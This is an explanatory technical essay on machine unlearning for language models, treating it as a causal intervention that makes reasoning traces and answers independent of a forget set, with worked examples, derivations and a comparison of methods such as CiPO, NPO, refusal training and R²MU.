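# Machine unlearning as a causal intervention: making outputs independent of the forget set given the question

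## Background: unlearning, causal graphs and the do-operator

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained AI model behave as if it had never learned from certain data. Most current work concerns large language models, which learn to predict text from a large share of the public web and memorise some of it. Deleting a document from a company's servers does not change a model already trained on it. Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters in a huge number of small steps, which spreads each document's contribution thinly across the parameters.

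Privacy law gives one reason to remove data from a model. Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, lets people demand the erasure of their personal data. According to *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the CNIL, the French data protection authority, that right extends to the model itself unless the model is anonymous. Large language models generally are not anonymous, since users can get facts about real people out of them. Copyright holders also want their data removed. *SoK* (2025), a survey by Ren, Xing and colleagues, notes that the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. Developers, in turn, want to remove hazardous knowledge, such as how to synthesise a chemical or biological agent, but the data behind it may be hard to list. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*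 (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fact or a capability can derive from records nobody has identified, so a convenient collection of documents to forget may leave out some of its sources.

The obvious remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the data, but for a large model this is usually too expensive. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of its released models, out of about $5 billion on computing for research and development. Retraining would repeat only the final run, not the experiments that led up to it, but the developer would have to pay for that run again with each new round of requests. The CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), an earlier version of the French guidance, suggests retraining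 periodically to handle several requests at once, but the GDPR requires a reply within one month, extendable by two. The current version describes retraining as particularly expensive and delicate, and lets developers consider cost when judging whether a request is proportionate. Unlearning methods instead adjust the existing model, aiming for the effect of retraining at a much lower cost. A few of them formally guarantee that the result is close to that of retraining.

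The forget set, F, is the training data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set, R, is the rest of the training data. The retrained model is a model trained from scratch on the retain set only. A user asks a question, Q, and the model returns an output, Y. For many language models, the output is just an answer, A. Reasoning models first write out intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace, C, so their output is the trace and the answer together. *CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026), which proposed the causal definition of unlearning examined here, aims to remove the target information from both. A model can state a private fact in its trace and then leave it out of its answer, but anyone who reads the trace still learns the fact.

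Li and colleagues describe their forget set as a collection of questions with their traces and answers, whereas Xu and colleagues define it as a subset of the training records. A document and a question about it are different objects, though easily confused, and the difference matters when asking what caused an output.

### An example with four cities

An invented author is equally likely to have been born in Lisbon, Oslo, Quito or Turin. The forget set is the one training document that states which city it was. The retain set contains no information about the author's birthplace. The question is where the author was born.

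We can define the document's influence only if the document can vary. Suppose there are four training datasets, identical except for the city stated in this document, and one model is trained on each. F now stands for that city. Each model answers the question with the city from its own document with probability 0.97, and with each of the other three cities with probability 0.01. Someone who knows the question but not which model is answering should expect "Lisbon" with probability 0.25 × 0.97 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.25. If they learn that the document said Lisbon, that probability rises to 0.97, so the output depends on the forget set.

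Conditional independence is the absence of any such jump. Y is independent of F given Q, in symbols Y ⊥ F | Q, if for every output y, question q and city f

P(Y = y | Q = q, F = f) = P(Y = y | Q = q).

For the author's birthplace, this means that all four models would have to have the same probability distribution over answers to the question. Li and colleagues make this independence the goal of unlearning and propose to achieve it by cutting the arrows from the forget set to the trace and the answer.

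### Observing a variable and setting it

Those arrows belong to a causal graph, a diagram in which each variable is a point and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The graphs used here contain no loops, so no variable causes itself.

Ice cream sales and violent crime rise together because hot weather increases both. Temperature is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlated. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, use this case to distinguish observing a variable's value from setting it, a distinction that ordinary statistical notation does not make. Days with low ice cream sales have less crime because most of them are cold, but closing every ice cream shop would leave crime unchanged. P(Y = y | X = x) is the probability that Y = y among cases where X happens to equal x. The do-operator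 is used to write P(Y = y | do(X = x)), the probability that Y = y when somebody sets X to x from outside. In a causal graph, setting X removes every arrow pointing into X, because X no longer depends on its usual causes, and leaves the other arrows in place. The resulting probabilities are the post-intervention distribution.

The two quantities can point in opposite directions. In the same book's worked example, half of 700 patients take a drug, and women take it far more often than men:

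| | Took the drug | Recovered | Did not take it | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 87 | 93% | 270 | 87% |
| Women | 263 | 73% | 80 | 69% |
| All patients | 350 | 78% | 350 | 83% |

Men recovered more often with the drug than without it, and so did women. The combined figures in the bottom row make the drug look harmful, since 78% of the patients who took it recovered, against 83% of those who did not. This happens because women, who recover less often with or without the drug, make up three quarters of the patients who took it and less than a quarter of the others. Sex affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

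To find the recovery rate if everybody took the drug, we weight the rates for men and women who took it by each sex's share of all 700 patients (51% men and 49% women). That gives 0.93 × 0.51 + 0.73 × 0.49, or 83.2%. If nobody took it, the same weights give 0.87 × 0.51 + 0.69 × 0.49, or 78.2%. Setting the variable by intervention therefore raises the recovery rate by five percentage points, even though the observed rate was about five points lower among patients who took the drug.

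With Z for the confounder, the calculation is the backdoor adjustment formula:

P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y = y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z)

Plain observation differs only in the last factor, where P(Z = z | X = x), the mix of men and women among the patients who took the drug, replaces P(Z = z), the mix among all patients. The formula is valid when Z satisfies the backdoor criterion, meaning that no variable in Z is a direct or indirect effect of X, and Z blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow into X. Such a "backdoor" path can make X and Y correlate without carrying any influence from X.

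If the two rows of the table instead stood for low and high blood pressure, measured after treatment, and the drug changed blood pressure, the arrow between X and Z would run the other way. No arrow would enter X, and the plain figures of 78% and 83% would be correct. The same numbers can therefore support opposite conclusions, and we can choose between them only by knowing the graph. Pearl (2009), in a survey also titled *Causal inference in statistics*, makes the general point that every causal conclusion rests on a causal assumption that can be tested only through experimental control, not with observational data.

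A causal graph involving a forget set is the same kind of assumption. But language model researchers have an advantage over epidemiologists because they can, in principle, rewrite a document and retrain the model, though retraining a large model is usually too expensive.

### Reading independence off a graph

A graph also shows which variables are independent, without any numbers. Dependence passes along a path, with or against the arrows, unless something on the path blocks it.

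In a simple chain, a light switch controls a circuit, which controls a bulb. The switch's position helps predict whether the bulb is on, but it adds no information once we know whether the circuit is closed. Conditioning on the middle variable, which means looking only at cases where it has a particular value, blocks the path. This is also true of a fork, where the middle variable is a common cause of the other two. For example, temperature affects both ice cream sales and crime, so among days with the same temperature, ice cream sales don't help predict crime.

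A fork could confound the four-city example. If the retain set also held an interview in which the author recalls a childhood in Lisbon, the true birthplace would be a common cause of the document and the interview. A model that had never trained on the document would still tend to give the city the document states, so the output would depend on F without any arrow from F to the output. The example therefore stipulates that nothing else in the training data bears on the birthplace. Rewriting the city by hand to make the four bodies of training data is a second safeguard, because it sets F instead of observing it and so removes the arrow from the true birthplace to the document.

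The opposite happens where two arrows point to a common effect. Conditioning on that effect, or on one of its consequences, opens a path that was closed before. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell illustrate this with two independent fair coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one of them lands heads. Among tosses where the bell rings, the first coin shows heads with probability 2/3. That probability falls to 1/2 if the second coin shows heads and rises to 1 if it shows tails. The coins also become dependent given the report of a witness who always reports a ring correctly but falsely reports one in half the cases when the bell is silent. Given a report of ringing, the first coin's chance of heads is about 0.57, and it falls to 0.5 if the second coin shows heads.

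The test for a whole graph, called d-separation, combines these rules. Two variables are independent given a set of other variables if every path between them is blocked. A path is blocked if it contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in the set, or a head-to-head meeting where neither the common effect nor any of its consequences is in the set. This holds only if the graph leaves out no hidden common causes.

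In the four-city example, the question Q, document F, trace C and answer A are connected by the arrows Q → C, Q → A, F → C, F → A and C → A. The document can therefore affect the answer directly or through the trace. Holding the trace fixed blocks the route through the trace but leaves the direct route open. It also creates a dependence between the question and the document, because the trace is a common effect of both. For example, if a trace mentions Lisbon, the document probably stated Lisbon if the question was about the author's birthplace, but the mention is no evidence about the document if the question was about the capital of Portugal. Conditioning on the question alone avoids this complication but blocks neither route, so the output will in general still depend on the document as long as the arrows out of F remain. Removing both F → C and F → A makes the trace and answer independent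 of F given Q, by d-separation.

The converse does not hold, because one variable can affect another and still be statistically independent of it. Let X and U be two independent fair coins, and let Y equal 1 exactly when they match. X helps determine Y, yet Y equals 1 with probability 1/2 whichever way X lands. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell set such cases aside because they require the probabilities to balance exactly, which rarely happens by accident. It is less clear that we can ignore them in unlearning, where a developer may train a model specifically until its outputs look independent of the forget set. Such training rewards cancelling the forget set's influence as much as removing it.

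## The definition: reasoning and answer independent of the forget set

Li and colleagues define unlearning on a causal graph with four variables: the question Q, the reasoning trace C, the answer A and the forget set F. They treat the trace and the answer as a single output, Y = (C, A), and want the model to draw it from the distribution

P_π′(Y | Q = q, do(F → {C, A}))

The symbol π′ stands for the model's parameters after unlearning, and do(F → {C, A}) stands for an intervention that cuts the arrows from F to C and from F to A. The cut is meant to make Y independent of F given Q, written Y ⊥ F | Q, for every question related to the forget set.

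The other arrows are Q → C, Q → A and C → A. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend on everything before it. The question comes first, then the trace, then the answer, so the trace can depend on the question, and the answer can depend on both. Bao, Zhang and colleagues call this pattern the full connection in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024). Li and colleagues cite that paper as a motivation for the graph, along with *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024), which also treats unlearning as a causal intervention.

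In their figure of the graph, Li and colleagues label the two cuts "Intervene on C" and "Intervene on A". The formula is more precise than these labels because it removes only the arrows from F. Intervening on C in the ordinary sense would remove every arrow into C, including the one from Q, so the trace would no longer depend on the question.

### Why the trace is part of the output

A fact left in the trace is visible to readers, and Li and colleagues add that it can also steer the later steps and lead the model back to the answer it was supposed to forget. Changing only the answer doesn't solve this. In one of their comparisons, training a model to end its original traces with "I don't know" cut its accuracy on the forgotten questions from 80% to 5%, but a score for leakage in the trace fell only from 0.79 to 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1.

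The four-city example shows the same problem in numbers. The four models are now slightly less certain than before, so each names the city in its own document with probability 0.91 and each of the other three with probability 0.03. Each model first writes a trace, which names a city with those probabilities. Half the time, the answer repeats the trace's city. The other half, the model draws a new answer from what it learned from the document, with the same probabilities. The answer therefore also names the documented city with probability 0.91.

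Suppose a developer cuts only F → A, so that a fresh draw picks each city with probability 0.25. The answer is still the documented city with probability 0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.58, because the document still affects the answer through the trace. Cutting only F → C also gives 0.58, because the document still affects the answer directly through F → A.

Requiring the trace and the answer to be independent of the forget set as a pair also rules out a less obvious leak, which independence of each part alone would allow. Suppose the cities are numbered from 0 to 3 and a model's trace names one at random. The model then picks its answer by counting forward from that city by the documented city's number, going back to 0 after 3. The trace and the answer are each uniformly random whatever the document said, but anyone who reads both can subtract the trace's number from the answer's, modulo 4,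 and recover the documented city.

### Deriving the independence

The independence follows from d-separation, but the algebra also shows which arrows matter. Before the cut, the graph lets us write the joint distribution as

P(f, q, c, a) = P(f) P(q) P(c | q, f) P(a | q, c, f)

Each variable has one factor, which depends only on the variables with arrows into it. Cutting F → C and F → A takes f out of the last two factors. With P* for the new factors, the distribution becomes

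P*(f, q, c, a) = P(f) P(q) P*(c | q) P*(a | q, c)

Dividing by P(f) P(q) gives the probability of the trace and answer once we know both the question and the forget set:

P*(c, a | q, f) = P*(c | q) P*(a | q, c)

The right-hand side doesn't contain f, so Y ⊥ F | Q. The derivation holds whichever arrows connect Q, C and A, even if the answer didn't depend on the trace.

In this graph, the output is independent of the forget set F even without conditioning on the question, because F and the question are unrelated. That assumption is often unrealistic. Li and colleagues state their objective for questions related to the forget set, so the forget set determines which questions the objective covers. In practice, people who have read a document may also ask different questions because of it.

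To allow for this, we add an arrow F → Q, which changes the factor P(q) to P(q | f). Suppose that 30% of users ask which city has the Belém Tower if the document says Lisbon, but only 10% do if it names another city. A model that has never seen the document answers "Lisbon" to this question and not to any other. It will say "Lisbon" 30% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second, so its answers depend on F, but only because the users' questions do. For any given question, its answers are the same in both cases, and a developer can be responsible for how the model answers a given question. The derivation above still holds, because P(q | f) cancels just as P(q) did.

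Conditioning on the question can also create a dependence if a hidden variable affects both the question and the answer. Suppose half of all users set their accounts to Portuguese, and the application passes this setting to the model separately from the question. The model, which again has never seen the document, answers "yes" to "Was the author born in Lisbon?" 80% of the time if the setting is Portuguese and 20% of the time otherwise. If the document gives Lisbon as the birthplace, all users ask this question, and the model answers "yes" 50% of the time. If the document gives another city, only the Portuguese users ask, and the model answers "yes" 80% of the time. The answer now depends on F given Q, although no arrow leads from F to the answer.

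The question is a common effect of the forget set and the account setting, so conditioning on it makes them dependent. This requires both arrows into Q, so the hidden setting would do no harm if the document had no effect on who asks. A tester can avoid the problem by choosing questions independently of the document. For a model already in use, the problem can be avoided by counting everything the model receives as part of Q, including account settings, hidden instructions and earlier messages.

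### A target for the model to imitate

Li and colleagues also want the definition to specify what the model should write. They argue that earlier methods aim only at erasure or evasion. Some scramble the model's internal representation of the forgotten material, which can turn its reasoning into gibberish. Others train the model to refuse. Refusals are stock phrases that differ sharply from the model's usual text, so training towards them can be unstable. The model may also begin to refuse harmless questions, and an attacker can infer from a consistent refusal what the developer removed. The post-intervention distribution covers complete reasoning traces and answers, so the developer can train the model towards it.

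Independence alone does not provide this target. A model that replies "I don't know" to every question about the author's birthplace gives the same output whatever the document contained, so it satisfies Y ⊥ F | Q. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, point out a similar gap in their own definition of forgetting for image classifiers, which a developer could satisfy trivially by replacing the network's weights with a constant. The post-intervention distribution has to determine what the model should write, and this distribution depends on exactly what cutting an arrow means.

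### Cutting an arrow

The standard do-operator, written do(F = Lisbon) for the forget set F, would set the city in the document to Lisbon but leave the arrows out of F in place, and unlearning is supposed to remove those arrows. No arrows point into F in the four-city example, so do(F = Lisbon) gives the answer "Lisbon" the same probability, 0.91, as observing that the city in the document is Lisbon.

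Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, define a different operation that acts on the arrows themselves. They picture each arrow as a wire carrying the value of one variable to the mechanism that produces another. Cutting the wire leaves an open end, and the mechanism still needs some input there. They supply a random value drawn from the variable's overall distribution. For an answer with a single arrow from F, this gives

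P_cut(a | q) = Σ_f′ P(a | q, f′) P(f′)

where f′ is a replacement document that has nothing to do with the real one.

Their example is a vaccine that older people request more often and that works less well for them. Cutting the arrow from a person's decision to their infection corresponds to handing out the same number of doses at random. People still decide whether they want the vaccine, and age still affects infection, but their decisions no longer determine who gets a dose.

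Janzing and colleagues developed this operation to measure the strength of an arrow. They compare the joint distributions before and after the cut using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For a model that answers the birthplace question without a trace, the arrow from the document to the answer has a strength of 1.42 bits, compared with the 2 bits needed to identify one city out of four. After successful unlearning, the strength would be zero.

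### What replaces the document

With a random replacement document, the answer is "Lisbon" with probability 0.25 × 0.91 + 0.75 × 0.03 = 0.25, and each of the other cities has the same probability. The developer could also supply no document. Li and colleagues seem to mean this when they describe the ideal output as what the model would say if it had never been exposed to the knowledge.

A model without the document may still prefer one city. If the author's surname looks Portuguese and the model has learned that people with such names often come from Lisbon, it might answer "Lisbon" with probability 0.55 and each of the other cities with probability 0.15. This preference contains no information about the document, since the example assigns the birthplace at random. Golatkar and colleagues allow for such guesses by counting only the information that someone could extract from the model beyond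 what anyone could already infer. For example, anyone can infer that a deleted photograph of a face probably showed two eyes.

| Model | Lisbon | Oslo | Quito | Turin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, document says Lisbon | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Original, document says Oslo | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Arrow cut, random document | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Arrow cut, no document | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

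The last two rows hold whichever city the real document named, so both satisfy Y ⊥ F | Q. But they are different targets, and the notation do(F → {C, A}) does not determine which one the developer should use. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) makes the related objection that Janzing and colleagues' measure does not answer any clear causal question. In unlearning, each input corresponds to a different question. The random document shows what the model would output if someone had swapped the real document for another of the same kind, and the empty input shows what it would output if the real document had never existed.

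The random version requires a list of possible documents with a probability for each. The example supplies this list, but a developer with a single real document would have to invent the alternatives. With ten candidate cities instead of four, the probabilities in the third row would fall to about 0.1. The version without a document needs no list and is an ordinary intervention on a variable, do(F = none), although computing it exactly means retraining the model.

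*Explain, Then Forget* (2026), a paper on removing data from recommendation systems, contrasts the two kinds of intervention. Retraining sets the record of users' past behaviour to a version without the deleted data, and the developer must then recompute everything that depends on it. The paper's method needs less computation because it leaves the record and the model unchanged and changes only an arrow into the final output.

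If the document affects which questions people ask, the developer could draw the replacement from P(f′ | q), the distribution of documents given the question, instead of from the overall distribution. Suppose people use a certain wording mostly when the document says Lisbon, so that the wording alone makes Lisbon 70% likely. The answer would then be "Lisbon" with probability 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.65. This still satisfies Y ⊥ F | Q, since the answer adds nothing to what the wording already reveals. But someone who saw only the answer would learn something about the document. Janzing and colleagues call this ignoring an arrow rather than cutting it. They use the overall distribution because a person who cuts a single wire can see only the values on that wire.

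### One replacement document or two

A reasoning model has two arrows to cut, and Janzing and colleagues would supply each with its own independent input. The trace would receive one random document, f′, and the answer another, f″:

P_cut(c, a | q) = Σ_f′ Σ_f″ P(f′) P(f″) P(c | q, f′) P(a | q, c, f″)

The trace might then support Quito while the answer is Turin. In the four-city example, the answer repeats the trace's city half the time. Otherwise the model draws again, and if the two documents are unrelated, the second city matches the first only one time in four. The trace and answer disagree in 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5% of outputs. The rate is 8.5% for the original models, because two draws based on the same document match with probability 0.91² + 3 × 0.03² = 0.83. Using the same random document for both arrows keeps disagreement at 8.5%, and the output is independent of the real document whether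 the arrows share a random document or not.

Janzing and colleagues use separate inputs because cutting both arrows in a chain X → Y → Z should leave three unconnected variables. Correlated replacement inputs would leave Y and Z dependent. This reason does not apply to the unlearning graph, where C → A and the question still connect the trace and the answer after the cut. A shared document therefore creates no dependence that the graph rules out.

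How often separate documents would produce contradictions depends on how closely the answer follows the trace. Bao and colleagues tested this by replacing the traces of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, with correct or corrupted ones. On school-level word problems, correct traces raised the model's accuracy from 74% to 100%, and corrupted ones reduced it to 2%. On additions of six- and nine-digit numbers, accuracy stayed between 76% and 78% with either kind of trace, but fell to 23% when a sentence suggesting a wrong answer was added to the prompt. For addition, then, the question strongly affected the answer (Q → A), while the trace had no detectable effect (C → A). GPT-3.5 Turbo was not trained to reason at length before answering, so these results may not hold for current reasoning models. Bao and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning and training on human feedback weaken the trace's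 effect on the answer. Unlearning uses similar kinds of training, so it could also alter C → A, when it is meant to remove only the arrows from F.

Sending different values along different arrows has a longer history in causal inference. *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) calls this an edge intervention. It assigns a value to each chosen arrow, and arrows from the same variable can carry different values. Setting the variable itself is the special case where all its outgoing arrows carry the same value. Researchers can use edge interventions to separate a drug's direct effect on survival from its effect through a side effect. They ask what would happen if a patient had the side effect that drug a produces but otherwise responded as if they had taken drug a′. The cut of Janzing and colleagues averages over edge interventions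 whose values are drawn at random.

Researchers generally cannot test the assumptions behind such calculations by experiment, because no patient can take only one drug and respond to both. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen mention logic gates in a digital circuit as a possible exception. Language models may be another, because a developer can have the Oslo model generate the trace and the Lisbon model continue from it to the answer.

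Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen recommend discussing edge interventions only if we can at least imagine changing the part of the cause that acts along one arrow. For example, if smoking damaged the heart only through nicotine, nicotine-free cigarettes would switch off the arrow from smoking to heart damage and leave the others unchanged. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) adds a separate variable to the graph for each arrow out of the cause, which turns an edge intervention into an ordinary one.

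Li and colleagues' forget set appears to divide in this way, since each entry contains a question, a trace and an answer. A developer could rewrite the traces with Oslo and leave Lisbon in the answers. But the same parameters produce both kinds of text, and training on the answers can change the traces the model later writes. Unlike nicotine and tar, the traces and answers therefore don't affect an outcome by separate routes.

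If the graph included the model's parameters, the forget set F would have only one outgoing arrow, to the parameters, and the parameters would have arrows to the trace and the answer. Cutting the arrow from F requires only one replacement document, which affects both the trace and the answer. For an ordinary language model, this is the more natural reading of the definition, and it avoids the artificial contradictions.

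### Why the forget set has to vary

An existing model was trained on one particular forget set. If the document said Lisbon, then F = Lisbon with probability 1, so P(Y | Q, F = Lisbon) = P(Y | Q). The original model therefore satisfies Y ⊥ F | Q before any unlearning, even though it answers "Lisbon" with probability 0.91. Golatkar and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in discussing the information in a network's weights, since information is usually defined for random variables and a network has only one set of weights. For their main result on information, they treat the forget set as random.

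The independence therefore has to be a property of the whole process. Somebody chooses a document, trains a model on it, applies the unlearning method and asks the question. Writing π′(f) for the parameters that result when the document is f, the condition is

P_π′(f)(y | q) = P_π′(g)(y | q) for all documents f and g, with probabilities averaged over the randomness in training and unlearning

Because of this averaging, the random-document row of the table can describe two different processes. One produces a model that gives each city a probability of 0.25. The other swaps the real document for a random one and retrains, which might produce a model that answers "Quito" with probability 0.91. Each city would come up a quarter of the time only if the swap and retraining were repeated many times. Both processes satisfy the definition, but a user of the second model would get a confident answer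 that was probably false.

The definition includes the unlearning step because the unlearning method usually takes the forget set as an input. The document can therefore influence the final model twice, through the original training and through the attempt to undo it. If unlearning lowers the probability of the documented city to 0.01 and leaves the others at 0.33 each, the output still depends on the document. Someone who knew how the method worked could identify the documented city by its low probability.

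*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) reaches the same requirement by a different argument. It shows that training on two datasets with no data in common can produce the same parameters, up to small errors. Parameters therefore can't establish whether a model was trained on a given document, so the paper concludes that unlearning can be defined only for the algorithms that produce the model. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers use the term "machine unlearning" too broadly, also defines unlearning as a procedure that must work for every dataset and every forget set within it.

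Researchers can vary the forget set by repeating training and unlearning with different data. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) randomly choose about half of a pool of candidate data batches, train a model on them together with the retain set, and then unlearn them. They then try to guess from the final model which batches they used. Suppose that, for any forget set, the probability of every outcome after unlearning is within a factor of e^ε of its probability after training on the retain set alone. They prove that the probabilities after unlearning two different forget sets then differ by at most a factor of e^(2ε). When ε = 0, the two distributions are identical, so the outcome is exactly independent of the forget set.

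The definition also depends on which values F can take. In the four-city example only the city varies, so a model that always refuses to answer satisfies the definition. Li and colleagues' objection that refusals reveal what the developer removed makes sense only if F can also be "no document". With no document, there would be nothing to unlearn, and the model would answer "Lisbon" with probability 0.55. A refusal would therefore show that there had been a document, and so would giving each city a probability of 0.25. If unlearning doesn't change a model when there is nothing to remove, independence over this wider range requires the same probabilities as a model that never saw the document, which are 0.55 for "Lisbon" and 0.15 for each of the other cities.

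## Training a reasoning model toward the definition

Computing the post-intervention distribution exactly would require retraining the model, so Li and colleagues approximate it. In their method, CiPO (Counterfactual Unlearning through iterative Preference Optimization), the model generates a plausible false response to each question in the forget set. Training then makes that response more likely and the model's current response less likely.

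### Writing the replacement

The model that will be trained to forget writes its own replacement answers and reasoning traces in two steps. It first receives a question and the original answer, and is told to write a plausible wrong answer. This counterfactual answer must change every fact in the original, be no longer than it, and contain no hint of the original or of being counterfactual. In the second step, the model receives the question and the counterfactual answer, which the prompt presents as true, and writes a short, confident trace that leads to it. The second prompt leaves out the original answer and trace, although the model's parameters still encode them.

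The forget set includes a question about the full name of a male author born in Taipei on 15 April 1992. The original trace identifies Taipei as the capital of Taiwan, gives the name Wei-Jun Chen, confirms his date of birth and adds that he writes about sustainability. The replacement trace follows the same steps but gives the name Shun-Lin Kao, who has the same date of birth and writes about leadership. Both traces list two of the author's books and double-check the details. The two answers differ only in the name.

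Li and colleagues have the model write its own replacements instead of using another model. They argue that text in the model's own style makes training more stable and efficient, and that this approach brings in no outside data. However, the first prompt includes the original answer and asks for something different, so the replacement may depend on the forget set.

### The training loss

CiPO starts with a warm-up of three or five epochs (passes through the data), in which the model trains on the replacements in the ordinary supervised way. The loss is the negative log-likelihood

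ℓ_NLL = −log P(y_c | q)

where y_c is the counterfactual trace and answer together. When Li and colleagues skipped the warm-up, the next stage was unstable and separated the original and replacement responses only slightly. They attribute this to how similar the two texts are.

After the warm-up, each epoch begins with the current model answering every question in the forget set. Each fresh response, y_r, is paired with the fixed replacement for the same question. The SimPO loss then trains the model to prefer the replacement:

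ℓ_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_c|) log P(y_c | q) − (β/|y_r|) log P(y_r | q) − γ )

Here |y| is the length of a response in tokens, so each term is an average log-probability per token, and a long trace is not penalised for its length. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The constant β sets the scale, and γ is the margin by which the replacement's term should exceed the other response's.

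Suppose β = 2, γ = 1, and the average log-probability per token is −1.0 for the replacement and −0.2 for the leaking response. The expression in the large brackets is 2 × (−0.8) − 1 = −2.6, and the loss is 2.67. If training changes the averages to −0.3 and −1.5, the expression rises to 1.4 and the loss falls to 0.22.

The loss would also be 0.22 if the averages were −2.3 and −3.5, because SimPO depends only on the gap between them. The model could therefore widen the gap while making both responses unlikely. To prevent this, CiPO keeps the likelihood term and adds a retain term:

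ℓ_CiPO = ℓ_SimPO + α ℓ_NLL + ω ℓ_retain

The SimPO term is absent during the warm-up, and Li and colleagues set both α and ω to 1. The retain term is typically the negative log-likelihood of responses in the retain set, or a penalty for diverging from the original model's predictions on that set. Li and colleagues avoid DPO, a better-known preference loss, because it measures every probability relative to the original model, which may still contain the association to be forgotten.

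The fresh responses matter because a model can leak the same fact in a new way. In the four-city example, suppose the replacement is "Quito". The model might learn to avoid "Lisbon" but start to answer "the capital of Portugal". A fresh sample would include this new leak, which a fixed list containing only "Lisbon" as a rejected response would miss. Once the model writes exactly the replacement, y_r and y_c are the same text, so their log-probabilities cancel and the SimPO term stops changing the model.

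Li and colleagues argue that raising the probability of the replacement relative to the original moves the model toward Y ⊥ F | Q. But the loss has only one target text per question, while the definition requires matching a whole distribution. CiPO would push the probability of "Quito" toward 1, although a model that had never seen the document would answer "Lisbon" with probability 0.55 and "Quito" with probability 0.15.

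### The alternatives: suppression and refusal

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by lowering the log-probability of the original response. A log-probability has no lower limit, so the loss always rewards pushing it further down, and the model can lose the ability to write coherent text. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as it succeeds. With P for the original model and P′ for the model in training, its loss is

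ℓ_NPO = (2/β) log( 1 + (P′(y | q) / P(y | q))^β )

At the start, the two probabilities are equal, and NPO pushes as hard as gradient ascent. With β = 1, the push falls to 2% of its initial strength once the response is 100 times less likely than at the start. Neither method specifies what the model should write instead.

*R-TOFU* (Yoon, Jeung and No, 2025) compares three versions of refusal training, all of which teach the model to say "I don't know" (IDK). One of its questions asks which award the invented author Xin Lee Williams won for the book *The City That Crumbled*. Answer IDK replaces the answer with a refusal but leaves the reasoning trace, which names the award, unchanged. Direct IDK replaces both the trace and the answer with short refusals. For Reasoned IDK, GPT-4o writes a trace in which the model considers the question, fails to recognise the author or the book, and gives up.

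R²MU, from Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, instead scrambles the model's internal activations. It splits each text in the forget set into N segments and prompts the model to reason about each one. Training then pushes the activations M(r_i) for each resulting trace r_i toward a random vector u, scaled by a constant k:

ℓ_unthink = (1/N) Σ_i ‖M(r_i) − k·u‖²

An earlier method, RMU, does this to the texts but not the traces. R²MU keeps the RMU loss and adds a term that holds activations on worked mathematics problems close to their original values.

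Wang and colleagues tested both methods on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. In an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, 19.7% of traces still leaked relevant information after RMU, compared with 1.0% after R²MU. Both methods reduced final-answer accuracy from 62% to 31%. The model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark fell from 86% to 84% with the mathematics term and to zero without it. However, the judge counted irrelevant content as successful forgetting, so a trace of nonsense would presumably have passed.

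Li and colleagues argue that these methods risk gibberish, unstable training and over-refusal, and that a trace ending in a refusal can still mention the forgotten facts before the refusal. A replacement trace has the form of normal reasoning, which should make it easier to learn without damaging other abilities. *GUARD* (2026) similarly argues that earlier methods mostly disrupt traces without supplying a natural alternative.

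### Results on invented authors

Li and colleagues ran their main test on a benchmark also called R-TOFU, which contains 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. To get realistic reasoning traces, Yoon and colleagues rewrote the questions to be about real authors, collected DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on them, and had GPT-4o imitate that reasoning for the invented authors. A model learns all the authors and then has to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them (40, 200 or 400 questions).

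Three scores, all from 0 to 1 with higher values better, summarise the results:

- **Utility** covers questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. It combines word overlap with the correct answer, similarity in meaning to the model's earlier answer, whether the new answer implies the correct one, and a check for repetitive text.
- **Answer forgetting** uses the first three of these measures on the forget set and subtracts each from 1.
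- **Trace forgetting** compares each step of the original trace with the most similar step in the new one, by word overlap and by meaning. It also uses a language model's rating of how much of the forgotten answer the trace reveals. Again, each measure is subtracted from 1.

Each score is a harmonic mean, so a single low component pulls it down sharply. The scores for the 10% forget set are below, along with accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

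| Method | Utility | Answer forgetting | Trace forgetting | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.7211 | 0.1360 | 0.0516 | 0.6171 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0.9670 | 1 | not reported |
| NPO | 0.6327 | 0.2879 | 0.3069 | 0 |
| Direct IDK | 0.1124 | 0.9574 | 0.9052 | 0 |
| Answer IDK | 0.2317 | 0.9023 | 0.0930 | 0 |
| Reasoned IDK | 0.6069 | 0.3980 | 0.3077 | 0 |
| R²MU | 0.5169 | 0.5063 | 0.5730 | 0.5656 |
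| CiPO | 0.6629 | 0.5544 | 0.4468 | 0.5883 |

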